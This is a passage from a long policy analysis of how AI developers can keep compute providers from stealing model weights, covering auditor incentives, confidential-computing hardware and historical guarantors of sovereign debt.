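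A physical device at the edge of each enclave would also limit how fast data can leave. The draft's introduction gives no figure for the limit, but at one megabit per second, the 13-minute copy would take about 93 days. Auditors can check for such a device much more easily than they can prove that nobody has copied the weights.

The draft adapts the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Under those rules, a government official decides whether a room is secure enough, but Thiergart and colleagues give that decision to the organization's chief security officer or site manager. That may be reasonable for a developer guarding its own weights. But if a provider used the standard to reassure its customers, its own staff would be certifying that it could be trusted.

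RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has since presented a design for SL5 sites that run finished models, with one-way data links and mathematically verified communication rules. The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with leading AI developers, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*.

### No audits against the levels yet

By early December 2026, no compute provider appears to have published an audit against any of RAND's levels. One reason is that the standards are unfinished. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based partly on interviews with experts, found that there was no security standard specifically for AI data centers. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring tools built for office networks may not keep up with the traffic in an AI data center.

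The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. Its agenda for a workshop that month lists talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 draft and a government framework for a data center standard (NIST, 2026). The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that NIST guidance often becomes a condition of government contracts, so a final version of NIST's draft could reach providers that would never volunteer for an audit.

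The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) sets out how auditors should assess companies that host AI systems, but it is a general guide to AI security, not a test of how well a host protects weights.

Developers' security may not be much better than their compute providers'. Thiergart (2025) guessed in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. If so, a thief might find the developer's offices an easier target than the provider's data center.

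### What auditors miss

Auditors mostly work from evidence that the company gives them, so they are easily misled when senior managers collude. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine AI developers, but they concede that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. One of their examples is Wirecard, a German payments company. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, until 2020, when €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine banks turned out not to exist. A compute provider's managers could similarly give an auditor an edited log.

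Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two.

The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, which processes phone users' data in Google's cloud and is meant to keep it hidden even from Google. NCC Group spent 85 person-days on the first two phases, examining the design, the encryption and the settings of particular components. It concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing the data, unless Google as an organization decided to expose it. The review did not cover customers' model weights, but that exception matters to a developer that fears its provider's executives could decide to expose its weights.

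Scheduled visits also give a provider time to prepare. Volkswagen's cars behaved well only during emissions tests, and a provider could remove a device that reads memory before the auditors arrive. Suppose that the device has to stay in place for three days, and that auditors make four unannounced visits a year and would notice it each time. The chance that at least one visit falls within the three days is

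1 − (362/365)⁴ = 3.2 percent.

That would be enough to deter the theft in the example with $20 billion at stake. If the provider needed the device for only one day, the chance would fall to 1.1 percent, too low to deter it. Attestation, in which chips sign statements about the code they are running, could provide evidence between visits.

Even an honest audit can go out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis published *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security*, a critique of smaller AI clouds, ahead of its regular ratings partly because AI models had begun finding new vulnerabilities in standard software. A provider that passes an audit in January may by March be running software that many attackers know how to break. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

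A certificate can also be accurate but leave out the place where the weights are exposed. It might cover the service that customers rent but exclude the contractor who repairs the chips or a backup site in another country. RAND warns that a thief can bypass good defenses by finding an extra, less secure copy. A developer should ask for a list of every place that has held its weights and compare it with the scope of the audit.

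### The intrusion into Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft's cloud services had SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and FedRAMP approvals when hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into them in 2023. The hackers got into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul.

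The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's servers used to confirm that a user had logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. The company replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process caused a major outage. It had no automatic system for replacing them. Because of a separate flaw, the old consumer key also gave access to business and government accounts. Security checklists routinely include regular key replacement, so auditors had a fair chance of noticing at least one of these problems.

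A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion in June 2023, when an alert its staff had written for unusual mailbox access went off. The alert depended on detailed logs that Microsoft included only in a more expensive license, so customers with the cheaper license could not have set up the same alert. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, but later found no evidence for it. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

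Nobody suggested that Microsoft had helped the hackers, so this was a failure of care. It gives developers a strong reason to get their own logs from the provider as well as an auditor's report.

Microsoft has since given more customers the detailed logs at no extra charge, moved signing keys into better protected hardware and tied part of its top executives' pay to security. FedRAMP began shifting toward automated checks in 2025. But in January of that year the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the review board, which had got Microsoft to correct its account and was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

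Systems that pass government security reviews can still have serious gaps in oversight. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems that had passed such reviews. American escorts supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge their work. Several officials told ProPublica that they had never heard of the arrangement. Microsoft ended the practice for those systems within days of the report.

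### Who pays the auditor

An auditor may overlook problems because it wants to keep the client. Suppose that auditing a provider earns a firm a profit of φ a year, and that it would lose the client by reporting a serious failing. If it hides the failing, there is a chance s that someone exposes it, which would cost the firm R in other business. With a discount rate of r, a firm that cares only about money reports the failing if

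s × R > φ/r.

If a client is worth $2 million a year, the discount rate is 10 percent and a scandal would cost the auditor $150 million, the auditor is honest only when the chance of exposure is above about 13 percent. Selling other services to the same client raises that threshold. Brundage and colleagues note that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Several large accounting firms now have consulting partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and would risk more than an audit fee by displeasing them.

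People who recommend more audits can have a stake in them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts ranked better methods for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among possible security projects. Three of its authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, which sells such audits. They disclosed this affiliation, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

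### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two years of work with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its license for a false report.

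These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and put 73 percent of them just below it. When independent engineers measured the same plants, they found 59 percent over the limit.

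The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically within about ten days.
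4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the experiment. But false reports did not disappear. Auditors in the new system still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14 percent there.

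Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had good reason to worry about an honest report.

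Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered by itself, but this comparison was not randomized. They also caution that the results may not apply in other industries.

### An audit system for compute providers

Nobody has tried the Gujarat system on compute providers, but most of it could be adapted. Developers and providers would pay into a fund in proportion to their hosting contracts. An independent body would choose auditors at random from an approved list, pay them a fixed fee high enough to cover careful work, and bar them from selling anything else to the providers they inspect. A second firm would repeat a fifth of the checks without warning, and auditors whose findings it confirmed would earn more.

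A provider that can't choose its auditor also can't punish one for an unfavorable report, so φ/r in the inequality above falls almost to zero. Having a second firm repeat some of the checks raises s. If that firm repeated a fifth of them and always found what the first had hidden, s would be at least 20 percent, above the 13 percent needed even when the provider chooses its auditor.

Bribery would still be a danger, because a provider with $20 billion to lose could offer an auditor far more than any audit fee. Assigning auditors at short notice and drawing each team from several firms would help, because the provider would have to find and bribe several strangers quickly.

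The second check is harder for weights than for smoke, because a factory chimney gives off much the same smoke ten days later, while a theft of weights may happen only once. The second firm can recheck things that last, such as locks, staff lists and the software that starts each machine. To recheck events, it needs logs that the provider can't alter. The provider could send a copy of each log entry to an outside party as soon as it is written, so that managers couldn't edit the record before a visit.

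The body could also test auditors by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. With the consent of a few people at the provider, the body could send someone into a data center with a false badge or leave an unapproved device in a rack. An auditor that missed several such tests would lose its place on the list.

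Auditors would need the right to enter any building that holds the weights, open machines, question staff in private and read the records of every department, including the research division. Most current contracts do not give customers anything close to this. A provider would want limits on what the auditors could learn about its other customers, and while computing capacity is scarce, it could refuse the audits altogether. Governments are better able to insist because they can make such audits a condition of their own cloud contracts.

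The schedule for rechecking audits would have to stay secret even from the auditors. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. People at the firm had obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, and had revised the paperwork for those audits before the inspections. Former employees of the board had supplied some of the information after joining KPMG.

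Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If auditing one provider cost $20 million a year and each recheck cost as much as the original check, covering the six hosts in Anthropic's list of main agreements would cost $144 million a year. Ten years of audits would cost about 0.3 percent of the $483 billion that Anthropic has committed to those hosts. The shortage of qualified people may be more serious. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few firms know both data center hardware and AI systems well enough to find a hidden device. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of leading AI models, and most of them are not security inspectors. If the list had only three or four firms, a provider could guess which one would audit it.

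### Auditors as a new leak

Providers and developers can object that each auditor is one more person who might steal the weights. Suppose a developer estimates a 2 percent chance each year that its weights will leak through a provider, and expects audits to reduce this to 1.5 percent. The audits then make the weights safer only if the auditors add less than half a percentage point of risk.

Auditors can do most of their work without access to the weights. They need to know who can read a machine's memory, what software it runs and how much data has left the building. They could work in pairs on the provider's premises, using equipment that stays there, and take no files with them when they leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under strict secrecy agreements. They also suggest using AI to analyze or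 summarize records that are too sensitive to share directly.

The auditors' findings about the defenses may be harder to protect than the weights. A full report would list every unrepaired weakness, which would be almost as useful to a spy as a stolen badge. The provider should therefore get the details first, with a deadline for repairs, while developers get the overall result and a description of any failing that exposed their own weights. But telling the provider first gives a dishonest one time to hide evidence. If auditors find signs of deliberate copying, they should preserve the logs and tell the affected developer before they tell the provider's managers.

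## Hardware that keeps the provider from reading the weights

Confidential computing is meant to prevent a provider from copying a customer's weights, whereas an audit can catch the provider after it has copied them. The model runs in a protected area of the machine, often called an enclave, and the hardware stops the provider's own software from reading the enclave's memory. This reduces what a provider can gain by cheating, so it can work even against a provider that is sure it won't be caught.

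The protection doesn't have to be perfect. Let k be the chance that an attempt to get the weights out succeeds, and e the cost of the attempt. The promise then holds if

p × L > k × G − e.

In the earlier example of secret study, the provider's expected loss is $0.6 billion and its gain is $1 billion, so even a free attempt isn't worthwhile unless it has more than a 60 percent chance of success.

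*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out a design for running finished models this way. The two companies assume that an attacker controls every machine, disk and network connection outside the enclave, and that the provider may be that attacker. Their design therefore covers the case that Habryka raised, in which a provider's executive orders the theft.

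### One launch, step by step

On a machine with a suitable accelerator (the specialized chip that does most of the arithmetic), a launch goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights on its own computers and uploads them to the provider's storage. The provider can copy these files but can't read them without the key.
2. The provider starts an enclave that contains a loader, the program that will decrypt and run the model. The loader holds no secrets, so the provider may read its code.
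3. The main processor and the accelerator each sign a statement about their hardware, firmware and security settings. The processor's statement includes a short number computed from the loader's code, which changes if anyone alters the code. It also includes a public key that the enclave has just created.
4. The developer's key service checks the signatures, confirms that the statements are new and compares them with a list of approved versions. If anything differs, it keeps the key.
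5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can open it. The provider's network carries the message, but the provider can't read it.
6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the enclave and encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.
7. The model runs. The weights are now readable inside the enclave and the accelerator, but not to the provider's administrators or its hypervisor.

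NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes much the same sequence for the company's chips. The private key that signs an accelerator's statement is built into the chip at the factory, and neither the software nor the host machine can read it.

The weights are most exposed once they reach the accelerator. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, says that access controls on NVIDIA's H100 keep outsiders away from the accelerator's memory, but the contents are not encrypted. Some accelerators have no protected area of their own, so the main processor's enclave has to be extended to include them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method is not completely secure.

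### Who holds the key

The provider must not control the key service. Large clouds sell such services, which are the easiest to use because they already recognize the cloud's own enclaves. But a provider that runs the service could bypass its rules and decrypt the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. An intruder who took over the developer's cloud account could also change the rules.

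The developer can instead run the key service on its own machines, but then it has to build and defend the service itself. A third option is to create the key inside an enclave and never let it out. RAND's two highest security levels in effect require this, but it is hard to do on some current systems because their enclaves lose everything when they shut down. For an especially risky model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a launch needs it.

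A developer that controls the key can also leave without waiting for the provider to delete its files, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless. But an enclave that is already running keeps its key until it stops, so the developer would still depend on the provider to shut it down.

Encryption also helps with government orders. A provider without the key can hand over only encrypted files, so the government would have to demand the key from the developer, which could then contest the order. A thief might keep encrypted files, hoping to decrypt them years later. By then the model would have lost most of its commercial value, though somebody could still misuse it.

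Confidential computing does not prevent hold-up. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that the operator can still turn off the machine, block its network connection or refuse to start it.

### The cost in speed

NVIDIA measured how much confidential computing slows its B300 accelerators when they run Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights. Across 14 combinations of text length and number of simultaneous requests, it reduced output by between 1 and 7.5 percent, averaging about 4 percent. The extra work comes mainly from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the accelerator, so the slowdown is smaller when the accelerator does more work per transfer. The signed statements are normally checked only at startup.

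These are the chip maker's own figures for one model, and they don't cover training. If they applied to all the machines that Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI for $3.1 billion a month, a 4 percent slowdown would waste about $1.5 billion of computing a year. That is more than the $0.8 billion a year that a provider would lose by keeping a $13.3 billion bond in escrow. But unlike a bond, an enclave also protects the weights from anyone who breaks into the provider's systems.

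Engineering may be a larger obstacle than speed. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues found a substantial gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and systems in everyday use. Companies struggle to manage keys for many machines, and to investigate faults or break-ins when their own staff can't look inside the enclave.

### Which chips support it

The H100 was the first graphics chip with this feature, which became available in July 2023. elsiejang1 heard at an industry workshop that NVIDIA began the research because a single customer asked for it. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model in the earlier example would need at least 13 of them, and its weights are safe only if the links between the chips are protected too.

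NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links between up to eight accelerators. Eight B300s have about two terabytes of memory, enough for that model. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area across a full rack of 72 accelerators with about 20 terabytes of memory. NVIDIA lists the system as in full production, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start offering it in the second half of 2026.

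On November 9, Google announced the first TPU system for confidential computing that cloud customers can use (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). AMD, which supplies the system's main processors, says that the weights stay encrypted in main memory and on the way to the TPU, and that hardware isolation protects them while the TPU runs. Google claims almost no loss of speed, according to Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. But Google hasn't published key security details, and its documentation still stated that customers couldn't attach TPUs to its confidential machines, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (2026).

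Google had already built a hardened TPU platform for its own Private AI Compute service. NCC Group reviewed that platform but not the part of the service based on AMD's confidential computing, which the new TPU system relies on.

For Trainium, Amazon relies instead on its Nitro system, a set of custom chips and software that is supposed to prevent Amazon's staff from logging in to a host machine or reading a customer's memory. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, reports that Amazon has written 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that the software isolates customers' virtual machines from one another. In early 2026, however, elsiejang1 found no public evidence that Trainium encrypts its own memory.

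Amazon's proof is impressive evidence against software bugs. It can't show that the machine in a particular rack matches the design, and Amazon itself makes the chips that would confirm the match. Nitro therefore gives developers strong protection against hackers or a curious technician, but they still have to trust Amazon's management.

| Accelerator | Protection for customers in late 2026 | Scale | Who makes the chips that vouch for the machine |
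|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Available | Up to 8 accelerators | NVIDIA, with Intel or AMD |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | In production | 72 accelerators | NVIDIA |
| Google TPU 8tx | Announced in November | Unclear | Google and AMD |
| Amazon Trainium | Ban on staff access, no known encryption of the chip's memory | Individual rented machines | Amazon |

Training is less well protected than running finished models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left training out of their design, and Gekker and colleagues report that most current work leaves it out too. The design therefore doesn't cover most of Anthropic's computing, including training the unreleased models that a rival would most want.

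Developers are still putting the technology into use, even for finished models. Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among possible security projects. They said Microsoft was working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic.

In June 2026 Apple began moving some of its AI features for phones and computers to Google's data centers, using NVIDIA's Blackwell chips with confidential computing. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company adds to this protection by keeping a permanent record of every Google machine in the system and publishing the software for outside researchers to inspect. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google wrote open-source software for the host machines.

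Apple's example shows that a customer can get a rival to accept unusually strict checks. But Apple wanted those checks to protect its users' data, and it had built the models with Google's technology, so it had less reason than Anthropic to hide the weights from Google.

### CoreWeave's controls and OPAQUE's manifest

Of the six controls that CoreWeave announced in October 2026, only one would hide the weights of a running model. Four of the others limit or check access in different ways:

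- Customers can keep the keys to their stored data in their own systems.
- CoreWeave's staff need the customer's permission to access its machines, and lose access when the job is done.
- Attestation lets a customer's key service demand evidence about a machine before it releases a key.
- Encryption protects data that crosses CoreWeave's backbone network.

The fifth is CoreWeave's promise not to improve its own models with customers' material, which has no technical barrier behind it.

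CoreWeave announced that it intends to offer the remaining control, confidential computing. It planned to start with selected machines that customers rent whole, including an NVIDIA Rubin system with eight accelerators due in the last quarter of 2026. Without confidential computing, a customer's own keys protect the weights only until the model starts.

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for releasing keys. Under its Weight Custody Manifest, the developer signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet. A key broker sends the machine a single-use challenge, and the machine's chips sign a reply that ties the challenge to that launch. The broker releases the key only if the reply meets the conditions, and the developer can withdraw access later. A common format would be useful because Gekker and colleagues found no shared standard for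 checking different makers' enclaves.

Passing the standard's public test of 91 cases confirms that the rules work as written, but it proves little about a real data center. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains that the cases use invented evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload as one ordinary program, with a placeholder for the key. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. That is better evidence, but a developer would still have to test the machines it planned to use.

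### The provider always holds the machine

Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that defeat some protected areas when the attacker has physical possession of the machine. NVIDIA says its confidential computing doesn't cover physical attacks. Most customers can tolerate this gap because an outsider would first have to get into a guarded building, but the provider already has access to the machines because it owns the building and employs the guards.

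A successful attack on one chip could also affect others. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can sign false statements that the developer's key service can't distinguish from genuine ones. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

A provider can practice on its own machines that hold no customer data, with no risk that a customer will notice. Once it has a reliable method, k is close to 1, and the 60 percent threshold gives no protection.

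Even so, the hardware may deter theft by increasing the number of people needed. Without an enclave, three people might be able to copy the weights and study them. A physical attack on an enclave would also require hardware specialists and technicians with access to the right rack. If ten people knew about it, and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of discovery would be 9.6 percent. With $20 billion at stake, the expected loss would then be $1.9 billion, enough to deter the $1 billion theft. A provider that needed only five people would still expect to gain slightly.

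### Guards, seals and newer chips

Defenders of confidential computing reply that providers can guard the machines, fit them with seals that show tampering, and replace older chips with ones that resist known attacks. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, for example, describes custom circuit boards that are supposed to protect against physical attacks.

Guards and custom boards protect well against a technician or an intruder, but much less well against the provider's management, which can tell the guards to let someone in and knows how the boards work. A developer worried about management needs an outsider to check the machines.

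Seals are more promising because they leave lasting evidence. A provider can remove a hidden device before the next surprise visit, but a broken seal stays broken. If inspectors check a random fifth of the racks at each visit and notice nine broken seals out of ten, each visit has an 18 percent chance of finding a single opened rack. The chance that they find it within a year is

1 − 0.82⁴ = 55 percent.

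This assumes that the provider can't forge a new seal or swap the whole machine for another. A permanent list of machines, like the one Apple keeps, would make a swap harder to hide. Technicians also have to open racks to replace failed parts, so the inspectors would need to witness repairs or have a reliable record of them.

Newer chips can close known gaps, but the provider still has physical possession of the machine, and providers keep older chips in service for years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives reasons not to expect too much from commercial designs. Chip makers hurry to release products before their competitors, and buyers can't easily judge how secure a chip is. Proving that a physical defense works is also much harder than proving that software does.

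Aarne and Petrie wrote about treaties between governments, where a cheat might need thousands of altered chips to train a forbidden model. If inspectors took apart one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips. But a thief may need to defeat only one device to extract a finished model, and the same inspection would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding that device.

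A stronger solution would be a sealed module that stores the weights and can only run the model. Gekker and colleagues ranked this eighth in importance. The module would have no operating system or hypervisor to attack, and it would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Companies working on tamper resistance against the most capable governments estimated that developing this protection would take 18 months to 4 years. The complete module is probably several years away.

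### Whom the developer still has to trust

A developer that uses confidential computing depends less on the provider and more on several other parties. The first is the chip maker, which in effect guarantees the provider's promise. It controls the signing keys, and NVIDIA also runs a service that checks its own chips' attestation reports. A chip maker could defeat this protection by building in a secret way to read protected memory, either by choice or because a government forced it to. Apple reduces this risk by requiring evidence from at least two independent makers for any component that could leak its users' data.

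The developer also relies on firmware, the low-level software inside the chips. When somebody finds a flaw in it, the chip maker has to publish a fix and the provider has to install it. The developer must then remove the old version from its approved list. Otherwise, the provider could start a machine with the flawed version, and the key service would still accept it. Gekker and colleagues count dozens of components in even the best current systems, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. If there were 30 components and each had a 0.1 percent chance of such a flaw, the chance of at least one would be about 3 percent.

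The people who run the key service are another weak point, because anyone who can edit its rules can approve a machine that leaks the weights. An administrator at the developer could do this for a bribe. Requiring two people to approve each change would help, as would a record of every key released.

The last group is the reviewers of the loader's code. Attestation proves which program is running, but a program with a hidden flaw still gets a valid signature. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the developer and the provider both inspect the source code. Each should then build the program separately and check that the results are identical, so that neither can secretly add code. The reviewers also have to examine the tools that build the loader and any outside software it uses.

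The developer gains more independence from its host when another company makes the chips. Anthropic's main hosting agreements total $483 billion, of which about $251 billion goes to hosts that use NVIDIA chips. If those hosts turned on confidential computing, they could read the weights only with NVIDIA's help or by getting around its protections. Most of the rest goes to Google and Amazon, which design their own accelerators. Google's new system also uses processors from AMD, an outside company, but the weights become readable inside a chip that Google designed.

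## Guarantors who lend their credibility

A developer may trust a chip maker, an insurer or a foreign government more than it trusts its provider. If one of them backs the provider's promise, the developer has more reason to believe it. This is commitment transfer, though the phrase does not seem to be an established term in economics. *Bonds and Brands* (Flandreau and Flores, 2009), a study of government debt in the 1820s, instead uses the terms "transfer of credibility" and "transfer of reputation".

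Government debt is a good place to look for such transfers, because for centuries no court could force a king or a foreign state to repay a loan. Like a developer who gives its model weights to a compute provider, a lender to a king handed something valuable to a party that could keep it.

### Lending to a king

In 1617, James I of England borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan every year. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 percent and paid nothing more until 1628.

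North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use loans to kings to explain why reputation alone often fails to restrain a ruler. A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, but in a war in which he may lose his throne, future loans matter little to him. Rulers also broke their promises when they found a new source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants had begun to lend on a larger scale. Reputation is a similarly weak restraint on a compute provider that has another tenant waiting.

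In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit the king's spending, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. In 1694 a group of lenders formed the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts. If the government had stopped paying interest on its old loans, the Bank would have had to stop making payments, and the government would have struggled to use its new loans. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. The government wanted so much money because it was at war with France, but lenders also had to be willing to provide it.

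Parliament's veto protected lenders only if its members wanted the government to repay, according to *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002). Most members were landowners, who paid a land tax and could have lowered it by letting the government default. Lenders were safest under the Whigs, a party that united some of the landowners with London's financiers. *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (Stasavage, 2015) shows that between 1688 and 1715, the government's borrowing costs rose and fell with the size of the majority held by the Tories, the landowners' party. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage, 2007) argues that Britain's financial revolution was therefore secure only from 1715, when a long period of Whig dominance began.

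European city-states followed a similar pattern. Merchants did most of the lending to these cities, and Stasavage estimates that a merchant majority on a city's council lowered the city's interest rate by about 4.7 percentage points.

A provider could copy the outward form of the 1688 settlement by creating a security board that can veto any access to customers' weights. Developers should ask who sits on the board and whether the provider can abolish it. A board of the provider's own executives would give developers little protection, just as a Parliament of landowners gave little to London's lenders.

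An early French attempt to borrow through a more credible guarantor failed because the guarantor had no power over the king. From 1522 the Crown borrowed through the city of Paris, which had long sold annuities in its own name. After 1561 the Crown forced royal officials to buy far more of these annuities than it could service, and the city had to stop paying. When the Crown asked a national assembly for new taxes in 1576, partly to keep paying the annuities, the provincial majority refused to send money to Parisians.

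### The banks behind the bonds

Russia, Austria, Prussia and Naples kept up payments on their foreign loans in the 1820s, though none had a parliament that could stop its ruler from defaulting. Flandreau and Flores argue that investors trusted the banks that sold these governments' bonds.

Investors in London knew so little about foreign governments that a swindler named Gregor MacGregor sold them the bonds of Poyais, a country that didn't exist. But investors did know the banks that sponsored government loans. A sponsoring bank bought the bonds from the government, sold them to the public and handled the interest payments. The most prestigious was the house of Rothschild, followed by Barings.

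Flandreau and Flores list 23 loans that foreign governments raised in London in the 1820s. The Rothschilds sponsored five, none of which was in arrears at the end of 1829. Fifteen of the other 18 were. Investors seem to have expected this. The average yield at issue was 5.9 percent on the Rothschild loans and 7.7 percent on the rest, or 7.2 percent excluding an 1823 loan to a desperate Spain that yielded 16.7 percent.

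These averages do not prove that the Rothschilds made governments' promises more believable, because the Rothschilds may have picked governments that would have repaid anyway. Brazil is a better test, since it borrowed twice in two years and kept paying on both loans. Its 1824 loan, sold through other banks, yielded 6.7 percent and did not sell out, while its 1825 loan, sold through the Rothschilds, yielded 5.9 percent and sold well. Investors therefore paid about £75 in 1824 and £85 in 1825 for a bond that paid £5 a year. This is still weak evidence, because it comes from only two loans and the market also changed between them.

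The Rothschilds chose borrowers well and also supported them when bond prices fell. In August 1822 they agreed to sell a batch of Neapolitan bonds at 73 the following January. By then a political crisis in Spain had pushed the market price below 73, so they bought the batch themselves and held it until prices recovered a year later. They supported Naples again after the crash of 1825. In June 1826 their Paris branch held about £0.5 million of its bonds, roughly equal to Barings' entire capital. They could afford this because their own capital was about nine times as large.

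A reliable guarantor is expensive. When Portugal wanted a loan in 1823, the Rothschilds offered to issue its bonds at 73% of face value. A lesser bank, B. A. Goldschmidt, offered 87% and won the business. Goldschmidt then had to buy many of the bonds to hold up their price, and it failed in February 1826, by which time they had fallen to 73%. Portugal stopped paying in 1828.

The cost of a guarantee can fall as the borrower builds its own track record. Naples's first Rothschild bonds rose 12.5 percent above their issue price when trading began in 1821, which means the kingdom could have raised more money by selling them at a higher price. By 1824 the rise was only 0.7 percent. A new hosting company might likewise need an expensive guarantor for its first few customers and a cheaper one later.

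A bank could also sell a loan without backing it. Barings sold the Buenos Aires loan of 1824 on behalf of another firm and made clear that it was not vouching for the borrower, which stopped paying in 1828. In 1829 Alexander Baring refused to act as Mexico's agent, saying "I cannot consent to risk my name," according to an earlier version of *Bonds and Brands* (Flandreau and Flores, 2007). A developer that finds a small host on a large company's marketplace should check whether the large company vouches for the host or only lists it.

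### The company that could punish a king

In eighteenth-century France, lenders relied on a company that could do the king serious harm. Johnson's *The Cost of Credibility* traces the company's origin to the failure of an older system, in which the Crown sold the right to collect each tax to the highest bidder. The Crown often borrowed from the winner, then found it cheaper to ruin him than to repay him. Between 1598 and 1655 it broke more than a third of these contracts early, since it could always find another bidder.

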